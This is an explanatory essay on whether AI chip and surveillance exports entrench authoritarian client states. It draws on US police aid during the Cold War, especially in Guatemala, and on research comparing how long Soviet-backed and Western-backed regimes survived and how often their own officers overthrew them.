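# AI export partnerships and the entrenchment of authoritarian client states

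## Client states, entrenchment and what AI suppliers sell

In an AI export partnership, one country's government and companies supply another country with the chips, data centres and software that artificial intelligence runs on, usually for political as well as commercial reasons. In July 2026, for instance, the US Department of Commerce let the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy advanced AI chips without licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the country's help against Iran as one of the reasons. China and Israel also sell AI or surveillance technology to governments whose support they want against a rival.

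Several of the buyers jail people for criticising their rulers. During the Cold War, critics of American aid to foreign police forces and armies argued that it kept dictators in office and made them more brutal, and some writers now make a similar argument about AI. In *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (2025), the development researcher Dima Toukan warned that AI without adequate safeguards could strengthen authoritarian rule in the region and help governments suppress dissent. Toukan thought that AI might also weaken authoritarian rule, and that it was too early to say how well the Gulf states' own AI rules would work.

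### Patrons, clients and entrenchment

A patron is a stronger state that gives another government, its client, sustained military, economic or technical support in return for alignment. Alignment may mean hosting bases, fighting beside the patron or keeping a rival's companies out of the country.

Some client states are less weak than the word "client" suggests. According to the Commerce Department, Emirati investors hold more than $1 trillion in the United States. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) predicts that the July rule will increase Emirati influence over American AI policy, and finds that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The UAE is a client in that it takes American support and sides with Washington against Iran, but that does not mean Washington can tell it what to do.

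Entrenchment means that a government becomes harder to remove, more able to punish its opponents, or both. Researchers usually measure the first, called survival, as years in power or as the chance that a regime falls in a given year. They measure the second, called repression, by counting killings and political prisoners or by scoring countries from human rights reports.

Survival and repression need separate measures because a government can become more repressive without becoming more secure. A ruler may respond to a loss of power by ordering troops to fire on demonstrators, and the shootings may draw bigger crowds or turn the troops against the ruler. A government whose opponents have given up can last for decades with few political prisoners. Digital repression (censorship, internet shutdowns, the monitoring of online speech and arrests based on it) makes repression even harder to measure.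 If people believe that the police read their messages, some will stop writing anything risky, and arrests may fall while the government's control increases.

Much of the evidence on foreign support concerns regime survival rather than repression. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), the political scientist Adam Casey compared autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse while American, British and French patronage did not. This finding does not show how many prisoners those regimes tortured.

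### Two threats to a ruler, and four routes for outside help

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) distinguishes two problems that dictators face. The population may revolt, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control, and the officers, ministers and party officials with whom the dictator rules may want to take over, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

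An army strong enough to crush an uprising is also strong enough to seize the palace, so protecting a ruler from the population can increase the danger from his officers. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led South Vietnam from the mid-1950s until 1963, understood this better than the United States did. American advisers were building him a professional army modelled on their own, in principle outside politics, to hold off the communist North. Diem put political allies in the top commands, created several intelligence agencies with overlapping duties and raised a separate paramilitary force. His advisers complained that he was wrecking their work. In the podcast interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (Democracy Paradox, 2024), Casey described Diem's measures as rational for an autocrat who feared a coup. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers came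 close to overthrowing Diem, but the paramilitary force held them off until loyal troops arrived.

Outside support can affect these two threats in four ways. The most obvious is by strengthening the police and army. Weapons, training and equipment let a government break up protests, hold territory and find its opponents. The American programme in South Vietnam did this, but it also strengthened the army that Diem feared would overthrow him.

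A patron can also help a client government prevent coups by its own soldiers. Soviet advisers reproduced the Soviet system in client armies, subordinating the officers to the ruling party. In Casey's examples, Afghanistan and Ethiopia, this method made the armies less of a political threat than the ones Americans built, but they never fought as well as Moscow wanted.

Money also helps rulers against both threats, because it pays soldiers and officials and keeps bread and fuel cheap for everyone else. Toukan recounts that Gulf states used their wealth to prop up other Arab governments after the uprisings of 2011. The UAE can therefore be both Washington's client and a patron in its own region.

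Finally, a patron can publicly signal its backing. An officer considering a coup has to guess whether the patron would accept a new government, and state visits or large contracts affect that guess. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, lacked a clear signal during the 1960 coup attempt, when he telephoned the American embassy and did not get the unequivocal support he expected. Three years later the United States supported the coup that removed him, and about half a dozen more changes of government followed within a couple of years.

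AI exports could entrench a ruler by any of these routes. Facial recognition strengthens the police, and monitoring software can watch officers' phones as easily as students' phones. A big chip deal may attract investment and show that a superpower backs the ruler, even if the security services never use the chips.

Casey attributes the poor survival record of Western clients during the Cold War to the armies their patrons built, which were able to stage coups. A data centre does not create that risk, so AI support might protect a ruler where military aid did not. However, someone has to run the surveillance agency, and an intelligence chief who holds files on the whole elite could become a new rival. The Cold War record is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but it is a weak basis for prediction.

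### Chips, data centres and models

A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of tiny switches that do arithmetic. AI chips, such as those made by the American company Nvidia, perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in a single cluster, and that the building can cost up to several billion dollars.

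An AI model is software built around a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training until the model can turn an input into a useful output, such as a question into an answer, a recorded call into a transcript, or a photograph of a face into a name. Training the most capable models takes a great many chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer, so a government that could never train such a model may still be able to use it.

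Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* explains that compute attracts regulators because advanced AI needs many chips, inspectors can detect and count them in large numbers, and the supply chain is concentrated. A state that controls a bottleneck in that chain can decide who gets the chips.

Suppliers increasingly sell compute as part of an AI stack, which combines chips, data centres, cloud services (computing that customers rent over a network), models and applications. President Trump's 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, also includes networking, data pipelines, labelling systems and measures to secure the models, and lists software engineering, education, health care, agriculture and transport as possible uses. Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*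 reports a great deal of confusion about the term inside and outside government, and the Commerce Department asked the public whether the order's definition needed clarifying.

The important distinction for repression is between dedicated surveillance systems and general compute. Surveillance systems include spyware, which copies what is on a phone, and facial recognition software, which identifies people who walk past a camera. Vendors often sell facial recognition as part of a "safe city", a package of cameras, networks and police command centres. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells these packages more widely than any other vendor. Surveillance products can help catch burglars as well as dissidents, but buyers and sellers both know that the police will use them to watch people.

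The same general-purpose chips can read scans for a hospital or sort intercepted calls for a secret police, and an outsider looking at the building cannot tell which they are doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes, in discussing monitoring generally, that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there. Learning that would require the owner to track and report how the machines are used, which raises privacy problems, and would also require separating the AI work from everything else. If the owner is the state, or a company the state controls, the report comes from the party under suspicion.

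Spyware sales and chip sales call for different evidence. Investigators can look for phones infected with spyware, but for chips they would have to connect particular machines to particular acts of surveillance, which is much harder. The two categories also overlap, since a general data centre can process footage from cameras that a government already owns. The July 2026 rule opened both kinds of goods to Emirati government agencies. It covers AI chips and certain items that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category meant for police equipment.

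### Why correlation is not enough

Repressive governments seek out foreign surveillance systems, so if governments with these systems turn out to jail more critics than governments without them, it could easily be a mistake to blame the systems.

A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose 40 of 100 governments face serious unrest. Each of those jails 1,000 critics a year and each of the others jails 100, whatever equipment they have. If 30 of the governments facing unrest and 10 of the others buy cameras, the average buyer jails 775 critics a year and the average non-buyer jails 250. Buyers jail about three times as many critics, although the cameras have no effect in this example.

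Patrons' choices also distort the comparison. If a patron drops rulers who look likely to fall, as the United States dropped Diem, the rulers who keep their patrons will stay in power longer on average, even if the support never protected anyone.

Thailand may help researchers separate the effects of American aid from its causes. Field Marshal Phibun, who had returned to power through a coup in the late 1940s, offered himself to Washington as an anti-communist, but, as Casey told Democracy Paradox, the Americans were not interested. They changed their minds after the communists won in China in 1949 and North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Because events outside Thailand decided the timing, a researcher can compare Phibun's conduct before and after with less worry that Thai repression itself brought in the aid. However, the same events might have frightened Phibun into arresting more communists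 even without American money.

Good studies of foreign support look for accidents of this sort, or at least follow one country over time and compare it with similar countries that got no support. Even these studies can miss slow effects. *Between Foreign Patrons and Domestic Coalitions*, a conference paper on Kuwait, Tunisia, Jordan, Bahrain, Iran and Iraq, links differences in the durability of their autocracies to the coalitions that rulers formed in the early years of their regimes, and to the role foreign patrons played then. If patronage works like that, the big Gulf chip deals of 2025 could have a large effect on regime survival that no one will be able to measure for a long time.

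### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a police training programme of the 1960s and to a data centre contract of the 2020s.

1. What did the patron supply? Announcements are a poor guide. Before the July 2026 rule, only a "first batch" of the chips promised to G42, the Emirati state-run AI company, had arrived, according to Just Security.
2. Against which rival? The rivalry usually explains why the patron put up with the client's conduct, and sometimes, as in Thailand, why the support began when it did.
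3. What happened to repression? The useful comparison is with the same country beforehand and with similar governments that had no patron.
4. What happened to the ruler's hold on power? Here it matters whether the danger came from the streets or from the barracks, since support may reduce one and increase the other.
5. What influence did the supplier keep? This is leverage, the ability to change a buyer's conduct by threatening to withhold something that the buyer needs. An export licence, a government's permission for a particular sale abroad, is one source of it, because officials can attach conditions and refuse the next shipment. Once the licence goes, so do the conditions. Just Security points out that the limits on China's remote access to data centres in the UAE existed only as terms of American export licences, and that the July rule removed them along with the licences.

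## American police aid in the Cold War, 1962–1974

From 1962 to 1974 the Office of Public Safety (OPS), part of the US Agency for International Development (AID), ran a large programme to train and equip foreign police forces against communist movements. Besides weapons and riot gear, the OPS supplied radio networks, filing systems and lessons in keeping records on suspects. The programme is therefore the closest historical precedent for supplying information technology to another country's police.

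American police aid began under President Eisenhower in the 1950s. According to GAO's *Foreign Aid* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the Kennedy administration expanded it because of growing communist insurgencies. *US Police Operations/Latin America* presents the argument that civil police are better suited to this work than armies because they are always among the population, catching ordinary criminals, and can move quickly when an insurgency begins. *Police Role of Internal Security Forces in Internal Defense* (LaCharite and Wolfgang, 1972), a study for the US Army, suggested that arresting "subversive elements" early and dealing with the causes of unrest might cost less than fighting an insurgency later.

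To stop an insurgency before it starts, the police have to watch and arrest people who have not yet used violence. In the countries that received the aid, the government decided which students and union members counted as future insurgents.

### Money, training and equipment

The GAO puts the cost of American police training in 34 countries in 1968 at $60 million. *Human Rights and U.S. Training of Third World Police* (Bruce, 1988) puts the OPS's total spending at $337 million or more. South Vietnam received about 41 per cent of OPS money between 1963 and 1973, more than any other country.

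The OPS sent advisers abroad and brought foreign officers to its International Police Academy in Washington, which trained about 5,000 of them. Most were middle-ranking officers who took thirteen weeks of general classes, then three or four weeks on a speciality. The internal security classes in 1967 covered riot formations, chemical munitions, counterinsurgency intelligence and "Records and internal security". Some policemen also went to a Border Patrol academy in Texas, where CIA instructors taught them to design and make homemade bombs in what AID called the Technical Investigations Course. Sojourners' *U.S. Admission* reports that at least 165 policemen took the course, and that AID acknowledged the training after Senator James Abourezk inquired about it.

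The United States supplied police overseas with weapons, vehicles and telecommunications equipment. In South Vietnam, American advisers worked on police radio and teletype networks, a central records bureau and a national identity card scheme. Systems like these have ordinary uses, such as tracing a stolen car, but they also let an officer at a checkpoint find out whether someone is on a list of political suspects.

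### Guatemala

American involvement with the Guatemalan police grew out of the 1954 coup that the CIA arranged against Jacobo Árbenz. Árbenz was an elected president who had let the communist party operate openly and whose land reform threatened American companies. The Nation's *A Volcano of Documents*, a review of the historian Kirsten Weld's book on the Guatemalan police, reports that the CIA then used Árbenz's files to compile a list of more than 70,000 of his allies and gave it to the new regime. When American officials learned that someone on the list was trying to return secretly, they told the local security forces, which were still using the list in the 1980s.

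A list of 70,000 names is not much use to officers who cannot find the right one quickly. Weld describes the police as a "ramshackle assortment of rival security services". According to the *American Archivist* review of Weld's book, *Paper Cadavers*, AID helped them acquire filing cabinets and index cards and paid for courses in records management. A card index does roughly what a database does. An officer who hears a name from an informer can pull the card, find an address and a list of associates, and add the new report.

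Communications systems let several agencies share this information. In *The United States and Guatemala*, an essay based on declassified American files, Doyle recounts that in 1964 the Public Safety programme helped create a joint intelligence unit and a communications centre in Guatemala City to track subversives throughout Central America.

Late in 1965, after kidnappers had seized several wealthy Guatemalans for ransom, the military ruler, Enrique Peralta, asked Washington for help. He had reportedly just told his commanders to take no terrorist prisoners and to shoot to kill. John Longan, a Public Safety adviser stationed in Venezuela, flew in and concluded that the security forces needed to coordinate their intelligence and their raids. Under the plan he and a State Department colleague worked out with Peralta's officers, soldiers and police sealed off a section of the city and searched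 suspected hideouts. A small secret unit in the National Palace, in a room called "The Box", collected leads from every agency, including what prisoners said under interrogation, and passed finished intelligence to the raiding parties.

In March 1966 soldiers captured five people who had crossed the border from Mexico, including a communist party leader. Army personnel tortured them, security officers from the capital questioned them again, and their captors then secretly executed them. Using information from the interrogations, the security forces raided addresses in Guatemala City. They abducted, tortured and killed about 33 people in all, according to Doyle, who describes this as the government's first mass use of "disappearance", in which the state seizes people in secret and does not admit to holding them. One victim, the schoolteacher and union leader Victor Manuel Gutiérrez, had been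 on the CIA's list from the start.

American officials knew about the killings. Doyle and Osorio, in *U.S. Policy in Guatemala, 1966-1996*, summarise a CIA cable from that month reporting the secret executions, and The Nation reports that the American ambassador called the operation "a considerable success". Longan's own cable, from January, covers raids, roadblocks and a safe house, and does not recommend murder. But it also mentions that Peralta had offered cash rewards for communist leaders, dead or alive, so Longan knew that the government he was advising was willing to have them killed.

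That December the vice defence minister asked the United States to train squads that would kidnap leftists. General Porter, the American commander for the region, declined, but recommended full support for the existing "police improvement programs". By 1967 army and police units, including one from the National Police, were abducting and killing people in the name of anti-communist groups, most of which existed only on paper. Doyle quotes an American report from the period suggesting that the killers' target lists may have come from official files.

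Washington made little use of its leverage. Viron Vaky, formerly the embassy's second-ranking official, wrote in a 1968 memorandum that the United States had condoned the killings. He rejected the excuse that nothing could have been done, "for we never really tried", but his memorandum did not change the policy.

### The police archive

The truth commission that followed Guatemala's 1996 peace agreement asked for the police files, and the government in effect replied that they were lost. In 2005, human rights investigators checking a police site for explosives found about 80 million pages of files there. *Paper Cadavers* (Weld 2014) recounts the discovery and what Guatemalans did with the files. According to Harper's Magazine (2007), a cabinet in the first room that prosecutors entered held dozens of folders marked with the names of famous assassination cases. Archivists estimated that in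 the 1980s the police held information on more than a million people, about 15 per cent of the population (National Geographic, *The Historic Archive of the National Police*).

The files helped convict some of the killers. In 2010 a court sentenced two police agents to forty years each for the 1984 disappearance of Edgar Fernando García, a union activist, almost entirely on evidence from the archive. The police had also recorded the licence plate of the car whose occupants shot Manuel Colom Argueta, a leader of the legal opposition, in 1979.

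It is harder to say how much the American filing system contributed to such crimes. Weld's researchers found many unsigned scraps by barely literate agents and few documents that proved a crime outright. Guberek and Hedstrom (2017) studied how police records hid deaths, so a file that records no crime is weak evidence that none occurred. Most of the pages that archivists had restored by 2013 date from 1975 to 1985, after the American programme had closed. These dates may mean that the training had lasting effects, as a 1971 Senate report predicted when it said that American influence would survive a withdrawal in "a kind of reflected half-life". They may also mean that Guatemalan officers needed no foreign help to keep lists of their enemies.

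The files mattered most in the cities, where the police were looking for particular people. In the countryside, the army destroyed more than 400 villages in the early 1980s, and a CIA cable from 1982 describes soldiers treating a whole town as hostile if anyone in it resisted. The army didn't need an index of names to kill everyone in a village, so any effect of better police records should show up in the selective killing of organisers, lawyers and students, and much less in the total number of deaths.

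There is also no good comparison for measuring what the aid added. A historian would want a country like Guatemala that received none, but neighbouring El Salvador had an American police programme too. Repression in Guatemala had also begun before the police programme, which *Pushing Counterrevolution in Guatemala* dates to 1957. Doyle recounts that soon after the 1954 coup the country's political centre "vanished from politics into a terrorized silence". The police aid was one part of an American effort that included the coup, army training and economic aid, and their effects are nearly impossible to separate.

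The aid may have entrenched the system that the 1954 coup put in place in Guatemala. The left never took power, and the army and the landowners were still dominant when the war ended in 1996. However, the aid did not make individual rulers safe, since officers overthrew presidents in 1963, 1982 and 1983.

### Uruguay and the accusation of torture training

Dan Mitrione, a former police chief from Richmond, Indiana, advised the police in Brazil and in 1969 became the chief Public Safety adviser in Uruguay. The Tupamaros, a left-wing guerrilla group, kidnapped him in Montevideo in 1970 and killed him that August.

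After his death, critics accused Mitrione of teaching torture, but the accusation remains disputed. The journalist A. J. Langguth made a case against American police aid in Brazil and Uruguay in a 1978 book, and *The New York Times* printed an article attacking his claims a month before its publication. The Guatemalan evidence is stronger because it comes from the American government's own cables, and it concerns how the security forces organised their work rather than what one man taught.

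Uruguay also differs from Guatemala in that an elected government received the aid. But in 1973 the president dissolved parliament with the army's backing, which better police work could not prevent, and a dictatorship followed.

Historians disagree about where the programme's methods came from. Jeremy Kuzmarov's *Modernizing Repression* (2012), as Small Wars Journal summarises it, argues that the United States essentially exported techniques of repression that its police had developed at home. The historian Stuart Schrader thinks the techniques travelled in both directions. His account makes it harder to treat recipient governments as passive, and the Guatemalan record supports him on this point, since Peralta gave his shoot-to-kill order before Longan arrived.

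### How officials defended the programme

OPS officials argued that professional police would be less brutal. Byron Engle, who ran the office from 1962 to 1973, had retrained the Japanese police during the American occupation and believed that this had turned them into servants of the public. The Washington academy was supposed to do the same for the police of poorer countries. Bruce points out that Americans had an authority in occupied Japan that they could not easily have elsewhere. In addition, Shuichi Sugai, a law professor in Kyoto, wrote in 1957 that the Japanese police had nearly gone back to the pre-war system.

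Bruce tested the officials' claim by interviewing academy trainees in Washington and former trainees in Indonesia. They had enjoyed their stay in the United States but ignored any teaching they disliked or did not understand. Their commanders had chosen them for loyalty, and as middle-ranking officers they had no power to make reforms. The OPS cited its graduates' promotions as evidence that the training worked, but the trainees thought promotion depended on pleasing their superiors at home, which could mean rejecting human rights. Although interviews cannot measure how these men behaved afterwards, they undermine the officials' explanation of how the training was supposed to work. Bruce concludes that the training was more likely to reinforce a police force's habits than to change them. The OPS's own evaluation of its work in El Salvador listed better riot control and records among the achievements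 and did not mention human rights.

Officials also argued that the alternative was communist rule. In 1971, when a congressional subcommittee was about to examine the Guatemalan programme, the embassy told Washington that a communist government would be considerably more repressive than the current one. The embassy conceded that the Guatemalan government sometimes detained and "eliminated" people illegally, but insisted that the police programme had no part in this.

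Repression in Guatemala seems to have enlarged the communist threat that Washington gave as its reason for the aid. The security forces killed many people who were not communists, and by the end of the 1970s they had murdered so many members of the two legal opposition parties that the parties ceased to exist. Doyle thinks that the destruction of the political centre helped push people into the armed struggle. By American estimates the guerrillas had about 4,000 fighters around then. Cuban arms and the example of the 1979 revolution in Nicaragua also helped them, so repression was not the only cause. Defenders of the aid could fairly say that it was meant to prevent a communist Guatemala and that none came, and no one can check what one would have been like.

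### The ban and its exceptions

By the early 1970s, members of Congress were objecting that the programme lacked clear policy guidelines and supported repressive regimes. *When NACLA Helped Shutter the U.S. Office of Public Safety* (Schrader, 2016) credits NACLA, an activist research group on Latin America, with helping to close the office. The OPS blamed a "left leaning turn" in Congress and a sympathetic press.

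Congress restricted police aid in 1973 and went further in December 1974 with section 660 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which led to the closure of the Office of Public Safety (OPS). From July 1975, section 660 barred the use of money under the Act for training, advice or financial support for foreign police or prisons, or for any foreign government's "program of internal intelligence or surveillance".

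The ban applied to foreign aid money, so other departments could still train foreign police from their own budgets. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation continued their work on drug trafficking and other crimes. The ban also did not cover equipment that foreign governments paid for themselves. In January 1975 the head of a Guatemalan presidential intelligence unit, which monitored all foreign travel, got permission for an American trip to obtain a powerful computer, made by IBM, for use in security.

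In a February 1981 memorandum filed as *Sendings from Maurice Stans and Eugene Methvin*, Richard Allen, President Reagan's national security adviser, called the closed academy "an important part of our arsenal of weapons to combat terrorism" and suggested recreating something like it. Three years later a commission led by Henry Kissinger asked Congress to consider lifting the ban, arguing that it kept the United States from improving the human rights conduct of Central American police. Engle and his colleagues had made the same argument for the academy.

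Congress kept section 660 but added exceptions for particular purposes and countries. It allowed police aid to Haiti from 1982 to stop illegal emigration, anti-terrorism training from 1983, and help with criminal investigations across Latin America from 1985. Police in El Salvador and Honduras became eligible for aid for 1986 and 1987 if the president certified significant progress on human rights. Later laws covered drug enforcement and the new police force in Panama. The version of the law on OpenJurist's *22 USC 2420* also exempts training in countries emerging from instability if the training covers human rights.

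In the 1990 fiscal year, GAO found American police aid going to 125 countries, more than three times as many as in 1968. The auditors traced at least $117 million, less than the 1968 budget of roughly $225 million in 1990 prices, but could not establish the full cost because some agencies did not track it. In 2008 the Mérida Initiative, an anti-drug package, gave $400 million to Mexico and $65 million to Central America, part of it for police training. In These Times' *Reinventing Demons*, which is critical of such aid, judged that this nearly completed the dismantling of the 1974 ban.

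## Soviet and Western client regimes, 1946–2010

Adam Casey's research suggests that Guatemala's succession of coups was fairly typical of Western clients. Casey told Democracy Paradox that American-backed dictatorships suffered "countless coups", but that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed one.

### What Casey compared

In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey tested the widely held but rarely checked assumption that great powers prop up client dictatorships. Casey listed every autocratic client of the United States, the Soviet Union, France or Britain and compared their risk of collapse with that of autocracies without such a sponsor.

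This section compares regimes, which can outlast individual rulers. A regime is roughly the group that holds power and its rules for choosing leaders. When a Saudi king dies and his brother succeeds him, the regime survives. When colonels arrest a civilian dictator and set up a junta, the old regime has ended, even if the junta is just as undemocratic and as friendly to the same patron.

Only Soviet sponsorship was associated with a lower risk of regime collapse. Casey said in an interview that Western-backed autocracies stayed in power for about as many years as autocracies with no foreign support, despite billions in economic and military aid.

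Western aid may have protected rulers from rebels while making their own armies more dangerous to them, so that the two effects cancelled out. Washington may also have tended to back governments already in trouble, as it did in South Vietnam, where it intervened because of the communist threat. If so, aid may have helped its clients last as long as ordinary dictatorships. This choice of clients explains the finding about coups less well, because the danger that attracted American aid was usually communism, while the people who then removed the ruler were often his own officers.

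Casey's 2024 book, *Up in Arms*, finds that foreign-backed dictatorships lasted a little longer on average than other autocracies, but Casey attributes the whole difference to the Soviet-backed regimes. The finding is therefore consistent with the article, because the average combines Soviet and Western clients. For example, if 10 Soviet clients lasted 30 years each, and 30 Western clients and all autocracies without a patron lasted 15 years each, the average client would last almost 19 years.

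The Saudi monarchy is one of the exceptions among Western clients. Casey said in the interview that American-backed regimes more often resembled one of Guatemala's several juntas than the Saudi royal family. This matters when applying the averages to the Gulf monarchies now buying AI chips, because they belong to the unusual group that lasted.

### Commissars and secret policemen

The Soviet method dates from the Russian civil war. The Bolsheviks had taken power with few armed supporters and needed an army quickly, but the only trained officers had served the Tsar. The party feared that one of them would become another Napoleon and end the revolution, so it placed political commissars alongside them.

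Each commander worked beside a political commissar, a party member who at first had to countersign the commander's orders. The security service, which later became the KGB, also placed an officer from its Special Department alongside them. The department's official job was military counterintelligence, which in most countries means catching foreign spies. But the Bolsheviks assumed that foreign enemies were behind all domestic opposition, so in practice the department looked for disloyal officers. The party also recruited members throughout the ranks.

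This arrangement made a coup hard to organise. A colonel who wants to seize the capital needs other units to join or at least stay in barracks, and must sound out their commanders in secret. Under the Soviet system he must also win over or deceive his own commissar, escape the notice of a security officer who reports to a different ministry, and trust that every colonel he approaches can do the same, since one failure exposes everyone. Casey's example of how well this worked is Stalin's purge of the army in the 1930s. By Casey's account it killed about 60 per cent of the officers above the rank of brigadier, yet no coup attempt followed.

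Few dictators can simply copy the system, because officers hate losing authority to political appointees, who may be much younger. Officers can also see the change coming, so the ruler is in most danger after he has announced the new controls and before they work. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana tried to subordinate his army, and it removed him in 1966. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya tried the same thing and nearly fell in 1975, but he tightened his hold after each failed plot. By the end of his rule, Libyan soldiers could not get ammunition without permission from military intelligence.

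Casey attributes Gaddafi's success to luck. To avoid relying on luck, a ruler must either come to power in a revolution with his own army, as Mao Zedong did, or have a foreign power impose the controls on his officers. Soviet advisers knew how to set up the political and security branches, and their presence, or that of Soviet troops, protected the ruler while his officers could still resist.

Ethiopia was an American client under Emperor Haile Selassie. In 1974, officers of the army that the United States had trained and equipped deposed him. Mengistu Haile Mariam, who emerged as leader of the military government that followed, turned to the Soviet Union. When Somalia invaded in 1977, the Soviets sent weapons and advisers, and Cuba sent thousands of soldiers. The regime placed political officers and security agents in the army on the Soviet model. By 1989 that army was losing long wars in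 the north, and in May several of its most senior generals tried and failed to overthrow Mengistu while he was abroad. The regime lasted until 1991, when rebels captured the capital.

The controls may also help explain why Mengistu's army never fought as well as Moscow wanted. An officer who needs approval for his decisions and knows someone is reporting on him will probably not take many risks in battle. The controls protected the regime from its own soldiers, but the rebels still overthrew it.

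Moscow's support may not fully explain why Soviet client regimes lasted so long. Several of them, including China, Cuba, Angola and Mozambique, had fought their own way to power, and the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in social revolutions are unusually durable anyway. Casey, who has written with both, accepts that some Soviet clients were also revolutionary regimes, but argues that Moscow produced loyal security forces even where it had imposed the regime and there had been no home-grown revolution.

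The result also depends on who counts as a Soviet client. Nkrumah had Soviet help with his presidential guard, and Ghana's military overthrew him. Since Casey finds no Soviet-backed regime that fell to its military, he must not count Ghana as a client. That may well be right, because Moscow never controlled the Ghanaian army. But the finding then applies only to countries where the Soviet Union was deeply involved, and a looser definition would include some failures.

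### Armies outside politics

Western patrons also modelled their clients' armies on their own, as American advisers did for Diem in South Vietnam. A professional army that stands outside politics works in the United States because its officers regard a coup as unthinkable. In a dictatorship, the same model produced officers who had weapons, foreign friends and a high opinion of their own institution, and who might not respect their ruler.

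In South Korea, student protests forced out President Syngman Rhee in 1960, and in 1961 the US-built army overthrew the civilian government that succeeded him. According to Casey, the officers saw the coup as part of their military duty. Washington did not try to reverse the coup. American officials urged its leader, Park Chung Hee, to give up his uniform and govern as a civilian. He did so, but the regime remained a military one.

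A patron could tolerate a coup that removed a client ruler but left the country aligned with it. Casey describes a series of pro-American juntas replacing other pro-American juntas. But a junta's own colonels can plot against it, and one coup makes another more likely, so the patron's ally stays friendly but is at constant risk of collapse. Casey thinks this instability drew the United States into deeper interventions to rescue governments that its own aid had weakened.

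Casey calls the Soviet-backed dictatorships "horrifically repressive and unpopular". How aid affects repression is a separate question, which researchers have studied using American military aid to Egypt and other countries.

### Does American training cause coups?

If Western aid endangered rulers by strengthening their officers, the kind of aid should matter. Savage and Caverley (2017) argue in *When human capital threatens the Capitol* that training shifts power from the ruler to the army in a way that equipment does not. They reason that a ruler can redirect money or rifles to a loyal presidential guard, but not what an officer has learned at an American staff college.

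*Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017) uses data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 to examine the International Military Education and Training programme (IMET), which pays for foreign officers to study with the American military and includes lessons on human rights and civilian control. Of the countries without this training in a given year, 2.7 per cent had a military-backed coup attempt the following year, compared with 5.3 per cent of those with it. In a fuller analysis that controls for other differences between countries, any training roughly doubled the odds of a coup attempt.

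According to an article in Fair Observer, the yearly risk of a coup attempt in the average country rises from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent with the training. The risk in any one year remains low, but the gap grows over time. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 18 per cent at the lower rate and about 33 per cent at the higher one.

Training also seems to help coups succeed. About 61 per cent of attempts failed, according to The Journalist's Resource. Countries with recent training had 60 per cent of the attempts but almost two-thirds of the successes, which implies that plotters there succeeded a little over 40 per cent of the time, compared with about a third elsewhere. American weapons aid was associated with slightly fewer coups, as the argument about presidential guards predicts, and other foreign aid had no relationship to coups.

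Savage and Caverley argue that American policy should weaken the observed link between US officer training and coups, because the best predictor of a coup is a recent coup and the policy is to cut training after one. This addresses the worry that the United States trains officers in countries where coups are likely anyway. They add that Washington does not pick the most ambitious officers from around the world, but sets a quota for each country and mostly lets the government there choose whom to send. A dictator who feared his officers would presumably send the ones he trusted.

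Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had learned English in the United States and taught it on his base, where his popularity helped him take charge of a mutiny. After the coup, he wore the US Marine Corps insignia as a sign of outside backing. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian officer with a master's degree from an American military university, wrote a six-page plan, full of Pentagon vocabulary, for a coup that failed.

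Later research has made the case less clear. Theodore McLauchlin and colleagues collected data on many more American training programmes and found a link with coup attempts only for IMET (PRI 2022). Even the Pentagon's regional centres for security studies, which teach the senior officers most likely to be involved in coups, did not raise the risk. If learning from Americans were the cause, those centres should have had some effect. IMET may matter because it can give an officer up to a year in the United States, with the prestige and contacts that follow, or the officers who get onto it may already be more ambitious. After American-trained officers took part in another Malian coup in August 2020, Seymour and McLauchlin (2020) wrote in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?* that the question was still unsettled.

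So the evidence that Western clients lacked protection against coups is stronger than the evidence that Western training caused coups. This distinction matters to technology suppliers because, if a patron merely fails to prevent coups, some other product might provide the missing protection.

### When the superpowers withdrew

Around 1990 the Soviet Union stopped supporting its clients. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 after Moscow made clear it would not send troops to save them. Mengistu lost power in Ethiopia in 1991. In Afghanistan the Soviet-backed president, Mohammad Najibullah, survived the departure of Soviet troops and a coup attempt by his own defence minister, then fell in 1992, a few months after Soviet aid ended.

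Cuba, Vietnam and Laos kept their communist governments. All three governments had won power in their own wars, which supports the view that revolution explains part of the Soviet clients' durability. The regimes that had relied on Soviet force, such as those in Eastern Europe and Afghanistan, fell. Communist controls on the army seem to have had a lasting effect even after regimes fell, since Casey notes that post-communist countries have had few military coups.

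Washington had accepted juntas among its clients while communism was the main enemy. After the Cold War it could be stricter, as could the European Union, the International Monetary Fund and the African regional organisations, which suspended aid and recognition after coups. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001, found that dependence on Western aid made competitive elections after a coup more likely, but only after the Cold War. Military rule also became rarer. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, and under 10 per cent by the 2010s.

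Casey believes coups declined because holding office afterward became less attractive, not because the United States had learned to train armies that respect civilians. When officers in Burkina Faso seized power in 2015, the international reaction was so hostile that they gave up within about a week.

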